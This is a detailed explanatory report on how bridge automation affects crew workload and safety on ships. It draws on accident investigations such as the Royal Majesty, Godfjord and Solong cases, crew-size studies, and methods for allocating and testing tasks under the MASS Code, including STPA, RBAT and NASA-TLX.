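Maritime researchers have stronger evidence that automation changes bridge work than of how much it changes it. In *On Your Watch*, Lützhöft and Dekker (2002) reconstructed the grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty as the crew would have experienced it, to understand how automation had shaped the crew's assessments and actions. They concluded that automation changes the task it was meant to support, creates new ways to make errors, and delays the consequences of a mistake, so that people have fewer early chances to notice and correct it. It doesn't simply replace human work with machine work, even though companies often introduce it because of quantitative promises such as fewer errors, less workload and more efficiency.

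This matters for workload because an error that surfaces late leaves less time to deal with it, so the same correction takes up a larger share of the time available. But a single accident can't show how common the pattern is, and Lützhöft and Dekker didn't measure anyone's workload. *On your watch* (Lützhöft, 2003), a workshop paper with a title similar to theirs, outlines a broader four-year field study of navigation technology on Swedish merchant ships, which had reached 190 hours of observation by then. Watching people at work is a good way to discover tasks that no designer planned, such as improvised checks, but a qualitative study like this isn't designed to measure minutes saved or lost.

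Simulators allow a more controlled comparison. *Automated Functions* (Aylward, 2020), a thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, describes simulator tests from 2017 and 2018 in which bridge officers and the shore staff who monitor coastal traffic worked through realistic scenarios. The new functions were modest. Ships could share their planned routes with each other and with shore staff, who could check those routes and monitor the ships more closely. The tests with shore staff used ordinary voice radio as the baseline. Aylward combined observation, questionnaires, measurements of how the ships moved, and group discussions afterwards.

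Tools like these are supposed to support decisions and reduce workload. Aylward found that they disrupted established working practices on ship and shore, and that their overall effect on operators' behaviour remained uncertain. Disruption doesn't necessarily mean a higher workload, and some of it may have come from unfamiliar equipment. Still, if a function as limited as route sharing can change how both sides work, a company can't assume that a system that steers the ship won't change other work on the bridge.

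Even less evidence exists for ships already in service. The accounts of Yara Birkeland, Genbu and the other vessels described earlier give crew numbers and approvals, but don't record how busy the crews and remote operators are from hour to hour. The trial with one technician supporting three Norwegian ships would be an obvious place to collect such data.

### What happens if the company cuts the crew

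The feeder's owner has a financial reason to look at the average. Suppose a full day at sea consists of 20 open-sea hours and four approach hours. By the table's figures, the watchkeepers' active work falls from 812 minutes a day to 532. Three mates sharing the old total each worked 271 minutes, while two sharing the new total would each work 266. On paper, the company can dismiss one mate and the other two will have slightly less to do than before.

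But somebody still has to be on the bridge all day and night. The two remaining mates now alternate every six hours, so each stands watch for 12 hours a day instead of eight. That leaves each mate 84 hours a week off watch, and because STCW requires at least 77 hours of rest, only seven remain for cargo, mooring, drills and paperwork. The approach hour still involves 58 minutes of work, and a more tired officer has to do it. If that officer calls for help, the only other mate loses sleep.

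Kooij and Hekkenberg (2020), in *The effect of autonomous systems on the crew size of ships*, studied the same question using data from the Endurance, a 750-container ship that sails between two European ports with a crew of 12. Kooij observed and interviewed the crew, and the two researchers then listed the ship's tasks, how long each takes and which ranks can perform it. An algorithm assigned the tasks, starting with the most expensive, and searched for the cheapest crew that could complete them without anyone working more than 12 hours a day.

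| Phase of the voyage | Crew needed now | Navigation automated, usual roles | Navigation automated, flexible roles | Navigation and mooring automated, flexible roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival and departure | 9 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Normal sailing | 11 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Loading and unloading | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Whole voyage | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Automating navigation greatly reduces some individuals' work. With the usual division between departments, the chief officer's workload during normal sailing falls from full to less than 20 per cent. Yet the ship needs only one fewer person in that phase, because the people with spare hours still have other duties. Letting people work across departments reduces the number needed by two more. The crew size needed for the whole voyage doesn't change, because the crew also help to load and unload cargo, which on this route costs the owner less than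 hiring dockworkers. The result could be quite different with other port arrangements.

Even this cautious result probably makes automation look better than it is. Kooij and Hekkenberg remove the automated tasks from the list without adding new ones, such as cross-checking or resetting a system. Their algorithm also adds up the hours within each phase without scheduling them, which is reasonable for painting or routine repairs but hides short peaks in workload on the bridge. It allots no working time to the captain's ultimate responsibility for the ship. That is a fair simplification for counting crew, but a captain who has to supervise an automated approach will spend time doing so.

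Danish evidence of a different kind supports the same main point. From data on crew sizes and interviews with crewing specialists, Eriksen concluded that only the amount of work needed to operate the ship prevents still smaller crews. If so, relaxing manning rules would achieve little unless there was less work to do. Eriksen expects the work to decrease mainly on small ships, especially those on fixed routes. On large ships, maintenance accounts for much of the work, and removing the crew from the ship would hardly reduce it.

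### When automation does lower workload

Automation often reduces a crew's work, as unattended engine rooms have long shown. In the Delft study, mooring requires up to seven people at once, is physically hard and often causes accidents. A machine that holds the ship to the quay eliminates line-handling during one of the busiest parts of the voyage, and nobody has to follow each of its decisions or be ready to take over partway through. Kooij and Hekkenberg also see a possible safety benefit in keeping the crew and spreading the saved hours among them, because fatigue contributes to many accidents at sea.

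Results from flight simulators are mixed. In one experiment with 24 two-person crews, those who flew with more automation reported a lower workload, though only one of three measures of their flying improved. In another, airline pilots flew the same mission in either a DC-9 or the MD-88, a more automated aircraft derived from it, and the DC-9 crews reported a lower workload. Whether automation reduces workload depends on which tasks the system takes over and what it requires the crew to do in return.

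In a preliminary study by Ekkers and colleagues, which Bainbridge summarises, control-room operators reported less stress and a lower workload where the information they received fitted together and where the process was easy to control, by hand or through adequate automation. They reported more stress and a higher workload where events moved fast and where they often had to take actions that their controls didn't allow them to take directly. These correlations can't show that better controls caused the lower workload, but they fit the cockpit research, in which pilots struggled most with systems that were hard to redirect when time was short.

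The timing of the added work matters as much as the amount. On the feeder, automation makes the approach easier only if the new tasks take less than 12 minutes of that hour. Suppose the mate enters the arrival route and two alternatives while still in open water, and the ROC makes its routine calls then too. This moves five of the 17 added minutes to the quiet hour, where the load rises from 25 to 33 per cent. The load during the approach returns to its pre-automation level of 88 per cent, although rescheduling the tasks does not change the total amount of work.

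## What do accidents on automated bridges show?

Accident investigators can often trace minute by minute how a crew lost track of its own ship, which workload figures for an hour or a day can't show. They can do this because many ships carry a voyage data recorder, which stores sound from the bridge along with the ship's position, speed and radar picture. In most of the accidents they have reconstructed on automated bridges, the equipment worked much as its designers intended, but the people relying on it misunderstood what it was doing or had stopped keeping a lookout.

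### A position that nobody checked

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston in June 1995 with about 1,500 people aboard. Its bridge system steered the ship along a planned track using positions from a satellite receiver. Early in the voyage, the cable to the receiver's antenna came loose. The receiver then estimated the position from heading and speed, without correcting for wind or current. It signalled the change with a brief chirping alarm and a few small letters on its display. The autopilot steered by these estimates for about 34 hours.

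The officers believed that the ship was on its track. They still had to check its position, and they plotted it every hour, but they took the figures from the same receiver. On the last evening, one officer saw a radar echo roughly where he expected a buoy and assumed it was that buoy, but it was a different one. The officer who relieved him did not see the next buoy but told the master that he had. The ship ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 nautical miles from where the officers thought it was.

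The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) attributed the accident to the officers' over-reliance on the automated system, the company's failure to train them in it, the system's poor design and procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on several signs that the ship was off course. The MASS Code's drafters later dropped the hazard of over-reliance from its chapter on manning and training.

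A later collision between a containership and the fishing vessel Tremont involved another instrument that fed the autopilot. Someone was servicing the containership's gyrocompass, which supplies its heading, while the autopilot was using it to steer. NTSB investigators advised crews to work out which other equipment depends on a device before working on it. This is harder on a highly automated ship, where one sensor may supply the autopilot, the radar and the chart display.

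### Who or what is steering?

Mode confusion is a false belief about what the automation is doing or who has control. For example, someone may think the automation has control when it does not, or the reverse.

On the morning of 21 September 2015, the captain of the Norwegian passenger ferry Godfjord thought he had switched on the autopilot and set a course for Vågsodden, so he turned to some unfinished work orders on the chart table. According to Accident Investigation Board Norway's *Report on marine accident* (2017), nobody was navigating or steering. The ferry turned steadily to port for several minutes until it hit the shore at Kalvhyllodden. The lookout, who might have noticed the turn, had not come up to the bridge after departure. A minute or two of paperwork might have done no harm with the autopilot on, but because the captain wrongly believed it was on, he also had less reason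 to check the heading, which would have revealed his mistake.

The crew of HMNZS Manawanui, a New Zealand naval survey ship, made the opposite error off Samoa in October 2024. They believed the autopilot was off when it was on. When the ship didn't respond to their commands, they misdiagnosed the problem as a thruster failure. The ship continued towards the reef, grounded and later sank, though all 75 people aboard survived. The navy's court of inquiry found that the direct cause was a series of human errors that left the autopilot engaged when the crew should have disengaged it.

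Confusion about control can arise without an autopilot. Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain was entering the busy approaches to the Singapore Strait. Its commanding officer saw the helmsman struggling to manage both steering and speed, and ordered a second sailor to take over the speed control at the next console. In doing so, the sailors unintentionally moved the steering to that console as well. The helmsman found the wheel had no effect and reported a loss of steering. Because the two propeller controls were not linked, the crew at first slowed only one propeller, which tightened a turn to port. About three minutes after the report, the destroyer collided with the tanker Alnic MC, and ten sailors died.

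The NTSB gave the probable cause as the US Navy's lack of effective oversight, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate bridge procedures. It also criticised the steering mode in use, which allowed one console to take control without confirmation at the other.

The MASS Code's ban on control from two places at once would not have helped the McCain's crew, because only one console had the steering at any moment. The crew needed to notice that steering had moved to another console. On the invented feeder, requiring action at both the bridge and the ROC to transfer control would give better protection than a status light at each.

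### Alone with a ship that steers itself

On 10 March 2025 the containership Solong, bound from Grangemouth to Rotterdam at about 16 knots, hit the tanker Stena Immaculate, which was anchored off the Humber estuary. The tanker was carrying more than 220,000 barrels of jet fuel. The cargo exploded and burned, and Mark Angelo Pernia, a 38-year-old able seaman at the Solong's bow, died.

The UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) issued an interim report the following month. According to the report, as quoted in *MAIB publishes interim report on North Sea collision* on the website of IIMS, a marine surveyors' institute, one ship had kept almost the same course since 1:30 a.m. Its master, Vladimir Motin, had been alone on watch since seven. Neither ship had a dedicated lookout on the bridge, and visibility in the area varied between a quarter of a mile and two miles.

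The autopilot was steering, so Motin's job was to keep a lookout and decide when to turn. At his trial he described something much like the Manawanui accident. The Maritime Executive's *Solong's Captain Defends Actions, Suggests Steering Problems* (2026) reports him saying that he tried to switch to manual steering, thought he had, and found that the ship didn't respond. He said new stickers on the controls had confused him, and he recalled hearing that a sister ship had had a steering fault.

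The judge didn't believe Motin. In *R v Vladimir Motin*, Baker (2026) explains that the top button selected the autopilot and the bottom one manual steering. Another master had marked them with stickers of a robot's head and a ship's wheel in December 2023, because the original lettering had worn away. He had explained the stickers to Motin, who then worked with them for months without difficulty. The judge also noted that, on Motin's own account, he was half a mile from the tanker with no steering and a little under two minutes left, yet he neither ordered an emergency stop nor sounded the alarm. After abandoning ship, he said nothing to his crew about a steering problem.

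Baker therefore thought it more likely that Motin had kept no proper lookout from about ten o'clock ship's time, about 47 minutes before the collision and ten minutes before the tanker first appeared on the radar. The chief engineer and the cook were on the bridge with him for 20 to 30 minutes of that period. On this finding, Motin didn't know there was anything to steer around, so he had no false belief about the steering.

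After a jury convicted Motin of gross negligence manslaughter, Baker sentenced him in February 2026 to six years' imprisonment, of which he must serve four before he becomes eligible for release. The judge's account of the facts is a finding about what probably happened, made to decide the sentence, and the expert witnesses he relied on were master mariners without specialist knowledge of behavioural science. His account is still a reason to be cautious about mode confusion as an explanation, because a person who was not paying attention has a strong motive to claim it afterwards, and a recording of the bridge may not show what that person believed.

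Motin had also routinely sailed without the bridge navigational watch alarm, which sounds unless the officer presses a reset button at set intervals. Baker called this a knowing breach of SOLAS but did not find that the alarm would have prevented the collision. That caution seems right, since an officer who is awake and chatting can reset the alarm without looking at the sea.

A watch alarm can wake a watchkeeper who falls asleep, but only if it is switched on. On 22 May 2025, the 135-metre containership NCL Salten ran aground near Trondheim at about 16 knots and stopped seven metres from a cabin. *Second Officer Charged in Containership's Grounding Near Norwegian Home* (Schuler, 2025) reports that the second officer admitted to having fallen asleep while alone on watch. The police charged him with negligent navigation. He said that no alarm had sounded, and *Norway Confirms Bridge Alarms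 Were Turned Off Before Boxship Grounded* (The Maritime Executive, 2025) reports that Norwegian inspectors confirmed someone had switched the watch alarm off.

Smaller vessels have had the same problem. On a June evening in 2014, about a quarter of an hour after leaving the quay, the skipper of the workboat Nora Victoria switched on the autopilot and aimed for a beacon on the northern tip of the Norwegian island of Finnøy. The skipper then sat down and fell asleep, and the boat ran aground on that tip, according to Accident Investigation Board Norway's *Report on marine accident with Nora Victoria* (2015). It sank because someone later pulled it off the rocks with holes in its hulls and its internal doors open. The British trawler Crystal Stream was lost in Loch Fyne in June 2025 with a lone skipper on watch. Investigators found that its watch alarm was neither working nor connected to the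 autopilot, according to IIMS's *Dangers of lone watchkeeping and fatigue highlighted after loss of prawn trawler* (2026).

The MAIB's annual report for 2024, which the law firm Pinsent Masons summarises, draws on cases like these to call for a radical rethink of the watchkeeper's role. It finds no sign that collisions and groundings of merchant ships are becoming rarer. Marina Civil's *MAIB urges rethink on watchkeeping in 'the digital age' as collisions persist* quotes the MAIB's view that people "do not make good monitors", which agrees with the laboratory research on vigilance. The MAIB also says that watchkeepers are often reluctant to use the alert functions they already have, and it intends to find out why. Fitting more alarms may achieve little until someone explains that reluctance, because the Solong and the NCL Salten each had an alarm and sailed with it switched off.

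### Collisions with nobody aboard

Few investigations of remotely operated or uncrewed vessels are public. The most informative concerns a collision on Lake Erie on 10 August 2024 between a pleasure boat and a research craft owned by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). The NTSB published its findings in October 2026.

The craft was less than five metres long and shaped like a surfboard. It was in a hold mode that returned it to preset points whenever it drifted more than 150 feet away. It could not assess or avoid traffic, so a remote pilot had to do that, but The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety* reports that the pilot was working from home and that the craft's navigation cameras were off. At about 7:10 p.m., a 45-foot boat ran over the craft at roughly 20 knots. The impact threw the boat's driver to the deck and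 injured him slightly.

The driver had six decades of experience, but the craft was hard to see because it stood about one foot out of the water in three-foot waves. It also had no sound signal. The driver's radar and automatic identification system, which displays the positions that other vessels broadcast, were off, as the law allowed on a boat of that size. According to The Maritime Executive, the identification system would have shown him the craft, but the craft's fibreglass hull would probably have reflected little radar.

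Schuler (2026), in *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision*, reports that investigators found the monitoring passive and inadequate for the conditions, and that the craft in effect had no proper lookout. Rather than simply blame the pilot, they also found that NOAA had not adequately assessed the risk of working in an area with regular boat traffic. The NTSB wants NOAA to match its monitoring to each vessel's autonomous capabilities, location and operating mode. By that standard, a craft in hold mode may need closer watching than one on passage, although it looks less busy, because it stays in other vessels' way and can't move aside.

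The MAIB has not yet published its report on a second accident. On 19 September 2025, the Iceni Legend, a 22-metre vessel that carries technicians to wind farms, collided off the east coast of England with X18, an uncrewed survey craft of the Irish company Xocean. X18 sank, and the Iceni Legend returned to port with a damaged bow. Mason (2026), in *MAIB completes CTV and USV collision probe*, reports that the MAIB had finished its investigation by 23 September 2026 and would consult the parties before publishing. The investigation looked at whether the two vessels could see and communicate with each other.

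Both uncrewed craft were less than five metres long. Large ships are far easier to see and carry better sensors, so these collisions are weak evidence about a containership run from shore. The shore side of the Lake Erie case applies more readily to large ships. A company can put a qualified person in charge of a vessel and still leave it without a lookout if that person has no working camera and no instruction to keep watching.

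### Where the 80 per cent comes from

Supporters of autonomous ships often argue that human error causes about 80 per cent of accidents at sea, so taking people off ships should prevent most of them. *Risks and Benefits of Crew Reduction and/or Removal with Increased Automation* (Hannaford and Van Hassel, 2021) gives a range of 75 to 96 per cent for maritime accidents between 1912 and 2012, citing a study by the insurer Allianz.

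The same range appears in an earlier paper by Anita Rothblum of the US Coast Guard, although those dates suggest an analysis of a century of accidents. Rothblum collected results from separate studies of different kinds of accident, most of them from the early 1990s. The studies attributed to human error 75 per cent of fires and explosions, 79 per cent of towing-vessel groundings, 84 to 88 per cent of tanker accidents and up to 96 per cent of collisions. The two ends of the range therefore come from different samples. Rothblum also wrote that human error caused these accidents "at least in part", but others often leave out that qualification when they repeat the numbers. In 2021 the Polish researcher Krzysztof Wróbel followed the citations for the 80 per cent figure back towards their source, and the title of his paper calls the figure a myth.

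Without the qualification, the percentage means something different. The NTSB named four causes for the Royal Majesty accident, and a clerk could fairly record it in a database as "human error". "Equipment" would also be fair, because a louder alarm for the lost satellite signal might have prevented the accident. In the McCain case, the clerk would have to decide whether the error was the sailors' at the consoles or the Navy's in training them. Even the Lake Erie collision could be recorded as human error, although one craft was uncrewed. Hannaford and Van Hassel similarly write that removing the crew may only transfer human error to the people in a control centre.

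Thomas Porathe and colleagues, writing in Norway in 2018, raised the more basic objection that accident statistics record people's failures but omit the far more numerous times they noticed a problem and dealt with it. For example, an officer who slows down because a fishing boat is behaving oddly doesn't appear in any database. Automation would also cause new kinds of accidents, which past records can't contain. Hoem (2022) builds on this argument in *Risk Assessment in the Design phase of Maritime Autonomous Ships*, a doctoral thesis that Porathe supervised. Hoem describes the actions of human operators as the final and most important barrier against accidents, and expects much of the new risk to arise where operators and systems interact.

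Suppose, for illustration, that a fleet meets 1,000 dangerous situations in a year. Its crews resolve 990 of them, which nobody counts, and the other ten end in accidents. Human error causes eight of the ten, the familiar 80 per cent. Suppose also that a system replaces the crews and prevents all eight of those accidents, but fails in 2 per cent of the 990 situations that the crews used to resolve. The fleet would then have about 20 new accidents as well as the two with other causes, so the total would rise from ten to about 22. To do better than the crews, the system would have to resolve more than 99.2 per cent of those 990 situations.

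The objection doesn't prove that automation will make ships less safe. A system that never gets tired or distracted might well do better than 99.2 per cent in the open sea, and a working automatic lookout ought to prevent collisions like the Solong's. Hannaford and Van Hassel report an estimate from MUNIN, a research project on uncrewed bulk carriers, that its design, operated correctly, would be ten times less likely than a crewed ship to collide, ground or sink. From surveys and interviews with people who run ships, they conclude that accidents would not decrease overall. We still lack a count of the accidents that automation has prevented, because MUNIN's estimate is a calculation about a ship that nobody has built and Hannaford and Van Hassel's conclusion rests on informed opinion.

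### No denominator

Case reports are good evidence that a particular failure can happen and of how it unfolds. They can't show how often it happens, because a rate needs a denominator, such as the number of hours ships spend in a given mode. For example, if ships used autopilots for 90 per cent of their time at sea, autopilots would be expected to be steering in 18 of 20 groundings even if they had no effect on the risk, so that count wouldn't be evidence that they make groundings more likely.

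The total operating hours of uncrewed vessels are also unknown, so their collision rate can't be calculated. Two collisions in 10,000 hours would be an alarming record, but the rate would be a hundred times lower if the vessels had worked a million hours. Hoem concludes that there is too little data on the performance of autonomous ships for accurate numerical estimates of their risk.

The cases that reach investigators aren't a fair sample either. If a ferry captain forgets the autopilot in open water, notices after five minutes and corrects the heading, nobody files a report. Deaths, large fires and ships that stop seven metres from a cabin get far more attention. Investigators also know the outcome, so a faint chirp or an unfamiliar buoy can look like a much clearer warning in their report than it did on the bridge.

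Operators could supply much of the missing data by recording the hours spent in each mode, every unplanned takeover and every time a person corrected the system. Researchers could then compare ships and arrangements without waiting for collisions. The reporting template that the IMO is due to discuss in December 2026 would be a natural place to ask for these figures.

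## How should tasks be divided between people and systems, and how is the division tested?

Long before a ship enters service, the company has to decide how to divide the work between people and systems and persuade the Administration that the arrangement is safe. Once the ship is operating, records of takeovers and corrections can show how well the division works. The main document for the company's initial case is the task allocation summary. Under annex 1 of the MASS Code, it should state which functions and tasks people will perform and which machines will perform in normal, abnormal and emergency situations. It should focus on the four control actions and give enough detail to evaluate workload and "cognitive support". The Code doesn't define cognitive support, but the phrase presumably refers to how displays, alerts and procedures help people understand a situation and decide what to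 do.

After approval, the summary accompanies the ship's safety certificate, and the Code refers back to it on manning, crew training and the navigation system. If the company assigns one person too much work in the summary, the mistake can carry over into the manning document and the size of the crew.

### Building the summary

The IMO doesn't prescribe a method, but the Code's provisions on modes of operation and the blank form for the ship's record suggest most of one:

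1. List the tasks in each phase of the voyage, such as departure, open sea and arrival.
2. Split each task into the four control actions.
3. For each control action, name the agent (the person or software that performs it), the supervisor, and where each of them is.
4. Repeat the exercise for degraded states, fallback states and emergencies.
5. Add up everything that each person has to do at the same time.

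The form has no space for the fifth step. It is arranged by function, so the same remote operator can appear in six entries for one voyage phase without anyone noticing that all six duties fall in the same hour. A company can find such overlaps by sorting the entries by person and placing them on a timeline.

The Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) gives more detailed guidance on the third step. DNV developed it for the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA), which wanted flag states to judge autonomous ships more consistently. *The Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) method description* (Kvinnesland, Hoem and colleagues, 2024) allows only one performing agent for each control action. If two agents seem to share an action, the analyst splits it further or, if that becomes too detailed, names the agent that makes the decision. The supervisor must be a different agent from the performer, so that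 a system that fails to detect a ship isn't also responsible for noticing the failure.

The fourth step often moves work from systems to people. Under the Code, the responsible crew and remote operators should always be able and prepared to take over autonomous functions. Every task a system normally performs therefore needs a named person who is able and free to do it when the system can't. The company also shouldn't give remote operators tasks they can't do safely and effectively from the ROC.

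### Levels of automation

The Code's control actions closely match the four stages of a well-known model from automation research. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) also consider how far designers should automate each stage, using a ten-point scale. At level 1 a person decides without help, and at level 10 the computer decides and acts without consulting anyone. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto, and at level 7 it acts and then reports what it did. They recommend that designers judge a combination of levels first by its effects on people (mental workload, situational awareness, complacency and loss of skill), then by the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong decision.

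This adds a detail that the Code's form doesn't require. Suppose the feeder's navigation system plans a turn to starboard. At level 6 the officer might have 30 seconds to stop the turn, while at level 7 the ship would already be turning when the officer heard about it, so the officer would be checking a decision already made. A company could write "navigation system decides" on the form in both cases.

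However, a level describes only how one person and one machine share one stage of a task. It doesn't cover what else the person is doing or how the two correct each other's mistakes. A single scale also implies that more automation must mean less human control, although an officer with an automated traffic display and a simple override could have more of both. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to the researcher David Kaber, agree with him that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that researchers should move from artificial situations towards the problems that designers of real workplaces face. Levels are therefore useful for specifying a system, but a company can't cite them as evidence that people will be able to work with it.

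### The feeder's collision avoidance

Suppose the feeder's owner drafts the following entries for collision avoidance at night. Everyone and everything in the table is aboard except the remote operator.

| | Open sea | Port approach | Open sea, shore link lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquires information from radar, cameras and position signals | Navigation system | Navigation system | Navigation system |
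| Acquires information by eye and ear | Lookout | Lookout | Lookout |
| Analyses it | Navigation system | Officer | Navigation system |
| Decides | Navigation system | Officer | Navigation system |
| Carries out the decision | Navigation system | Officer | Navigation system |
| Supervises | Officer | Master | Officer |
| Remote operator's part | "Operator monitors" | "Operator monitors" | None |

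The owner has split the first control action in two because the sensors and the lookout detect different things. As Kvinnesland and colleagues note, a kayak may not appear on radar, so no radar alarm would sound, and a collision could kill the person in it even at low speed. A collision with another ship could kill more people, and the ship may meet other ships more often than kayaks, but the risk that remains after all precautions can be higher for the kayak. If the owner had assigned all information to the navigation system as a single item, nobody would have had the job of looking for kayaks.

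During the port approach, the master comes to the bridge to supervise the officer. This adds the four daily approach hours to the master's working day. The owner has to include these hours in the fifth step and check that the master still gets enough rest.

Losing the shore link doesn't change how the feeder avoids collisions, because the officer and the navigation system don't depend on it. The ship stays within its envelope, in a degraded state. But the ROC can no longer monitor the machinery, so an engineer aboard has to take over, possibly after being woken. The owner would miss this if they considered only collision avoidance. A separate entry should cover a link lost after a security incident such as a cyberattack. In that case the Code calls for a fallback state until secure communication returns, so the feeder would slow down even with an alert officer on the bridge.

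### What does "operator monitors" mean?

The entry "operator monitors" doesn't specify what the operator should look at, how often, what would count as a problem or what to do about one. The owner may still consider the entry harmless, or even an extra safeguard.

Kvinnesland and colleagues distinguish between active and passive human supervision. An active supervisor watches a function the whole time it is running and decides when to intervene, while a passive supervisor stays available and responds when the system signals that it needs help. A company that relies on active supervision should include it in job descriptions, procedures and routines.

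If "monitors" means active supervision, the duty is impossible. The remote operator already monitors the feeder's position and machinery. Adding collision avoidance would make three functions that each need constant attention, or 180 minutes of attention in every hour. The operator would have to switch between them and often be looking at the wrong one. Even an operator who spotted a danger couldn't steer without a handover from the bridge. The officer might also check less carefully, believing that somebody ashore was watching too.

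The owner could replace the entry with a duty that one person can perform:

| Question | Redesigned entry |
|---|---|
| What starts the duty? | A collision alarm, separate from the navigation system's software, that nobody on the bridge has acknowledged within a minute |
| What does the operator see? | The radar picture and bridge cameras, which open with the alarm |
| What does the operator do? | Calls the bridge, then the master, then warns nearby ships by radio |
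| Who covers the operator's other work? | The duty engineer aboard takes the machinery alarms |
| What if nobody responds? | The ship enters its fallback state by itself |

The owner should rewrite the other two monitoring duties as well. For example, the operator could spend two minutes checking the position every 15 minutes and five minutes checking the machinery every half hour. With two minutes of routine calls, that makes 20 minutes of work an hour, a load of 33 per cent. This leaves time to deal with an alarm, though the owner would still have to guard against inattention during a long, quiet watch.

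The drawback of the redesign is that a passive supervisor probably won't notice a failure that sets off no alarm. According to Kvinnesland and colleagues, choosing passive supervision lowers the rated effectiveness of the safeguards by one level in many scenarios. This matters less on the feeder, because the officer is still actively supervising and the safeguard the owner is removing was documented but gave very little protection in practice.

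### Looking for gaps with STPA and RBAT

Before testing the division, the owner should look for ways it could go wrong. A footnote to the Code's chapter on risk assessment refers to RBAT and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). As *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (2024) explains, STPA focuses on unsafe interactions between the parts of a system, while traditional techniques such as fault tree analysis focus on component failures.

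An STPA analyst first decides which losses the system must prevent, then draws a diagram of who controls what and what feedback they receive. Each controller, whether a person or a computer, has a "process model", a picture of what it controls and its surroundings. The analyst then identifies when each controller's commands would be dangerous. STPA calls these commands "control actions", a term the Code uses differently. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) lists four possibilities: a controller gives a command in the wrong circumstances, fails to give a necessary one, gives it too early or too late, or continues it for too long or too short a time. The analyst then works out how each of these could happen, including through poor design, human decisions and the way the company is run.

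On the feeder, one dangerous command would be to hand control back to the navigation system while salt still covers a camera. The officer might do this because the display shows "ready" whenever the software is running, even if a camera is blocked. The owner could change the display or have the software block the handover until the camera is clean. The same reasoning applies to the grounding of the Godfjord, whose captain wrongly believed that the autopilot was on. An analyst who asked what would correct that belief might have recommended an alarm that sounds when the ship is moving and neither a person nor a system is steering.

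STPA is therefore good at finding false beliefs, missing feedback and poor handovers. Researchers have also used it to study remotely operated ships. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) cites a review in which STPA was the only method applied with explicit attention to communication between the ship and the ROC. But an analyst can list "the officer takes over too late" as a danger without finding out whether the officer has time to take over sooner. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), a survey of 100 studies, found that researchers commonly combine methods such as STPA with models of human thinking to identify human error, which suggests that STPA alone does not fully explain why people make mistakes.

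RBAT is better at showing when a company relies too heavily on the same person. The analyst takes an unsafe condition, such as a ship that fails to slow down near a dock, and works out the worst credible result if nobody intervenes. The risk rating depends on how bad that result is, how often the ship is exposed to the danger, and how many effective and independent measures could prevent an accident. Kvinnesland and colleagues let the same person take part in several measures, but a measure counts only if it detects the problem in a different way from the others.

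In one of their examples, a ship has no valid voyage plan and could run aground. The navigation system might avoid the shallows by itself, an operator ashore might see the danger on camera or radar, or the electronic chart might sound an alarm that prompts the operator to act. They count only two of these three measures, because one fault could disable both the navigation system's response and the chart alarm. The feeder's redesigned entry needs the same check. If the separate collision alarm and the navigation system share a radar antenna, a broken antenna could disable both.

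For each measure that depends on a person, the RBAT analyst also asks whether that person can notice the situation, make sense of it, choose what to do and do it. Possible obstacles include too much information, conflicting goals, too little time and no chance to correct a wrong action. Kvinnesland and colleagues warn that companies shouldn't use training or procedures to excuse poor design.

RBAT also has gaps. Analysts accept or reject each measure on their own judgement, often before the design is detailed, although Kvinnesland and colleagues recommend a more detailed study of human reliability in doubtful cases. In RBAT, an operator's mistake counts as the start of an accident only where a person performs the control action. Mistakes in setting up or maintaining a system come under the broader category of systematic failures, so an analyst who looks only under "operator failures" would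 miss an error such as a mate entering the wrong draught. RBAT also doesn't directly cover one operator supervising several ships.

In either method, the people who will do the work may know things that the analysts don't. Hoem, who also helped develop RBAT, argues in a doctoral thesis for involving operators in risk assessment during design, when their experience can still change how tasks are divided. Companies often assess safety only after making the main design decisions, to check that the result meets a target. Hoem tried involving operators earlier, with a prototype control interface for an autonomous city ferry, but says the method needs further testing and development.

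### Testing in a simulator

Approval under the Code has five steps, some of which can run at the same time: preliminary design development, preliminary design approval, testing, final approval and operation. The company submits its task allocation summary and test plan at preliminary design approval, and submits the summary again for final approval. The Code's list of what the test plan should consider includes high-risk functions, faulty inputs, system failures and fallback states, but not workload or situational awareness. An Administration that wants measurements of either should ask for them before it approves the plan.

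The feeder's owner could use a simulator to compare the first draft with the redesign. The participants should be mates and remote operators like those who will do the job. Some trials should begin after several quiet hours, since fresh participants who expect trouble will probably do better than tired ones who don't. Each team should try both versions, with half the teams starting on the redesign, so that practice doesn't favour either version. Observers can record how close the ship comes to others, which calls people miss and how long they take to notice a failure.

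The owner also needs to know how hard people had to work, because two teams can avoid the same collision with different amounts of effort. A common measure is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. Participants rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration, each from 0 to 100. Higher numbers mean a heavier load, so a high performance rating means the person felt they did badly. In the full version, participants also compare the six items in 15 pairs and choose which item in each pair contributed more to the workload. The number of times a participant chooses an item becomes its weight.

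Suppose an officer gives these answers after a simulated port approach:

| Item | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 4 | 320 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Time pressure | 85 | 5 | 425 |
| Performance | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Effort | 70 | 3 | 210 |
| Frustration | 45 | 1 | 45 |
| Total | 330 | 15 | 1,080 |

The simple average is 330 divided by 6, or 55, but the weighted score is 1,080 divided by 15, or 72. The simple average is lower mainly because it gives full weight to physical demand, which hardly mattered. Neither score shows whether the job is safe, because NASA-TLX has no agreed limit. The scale is more useful for comparing two designs. The owner should look at the separate ratings as well as the overall score. Participants should complete the questionnaire straight after the busiest period, so that the ratings describe the peak and not the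 whole watch.

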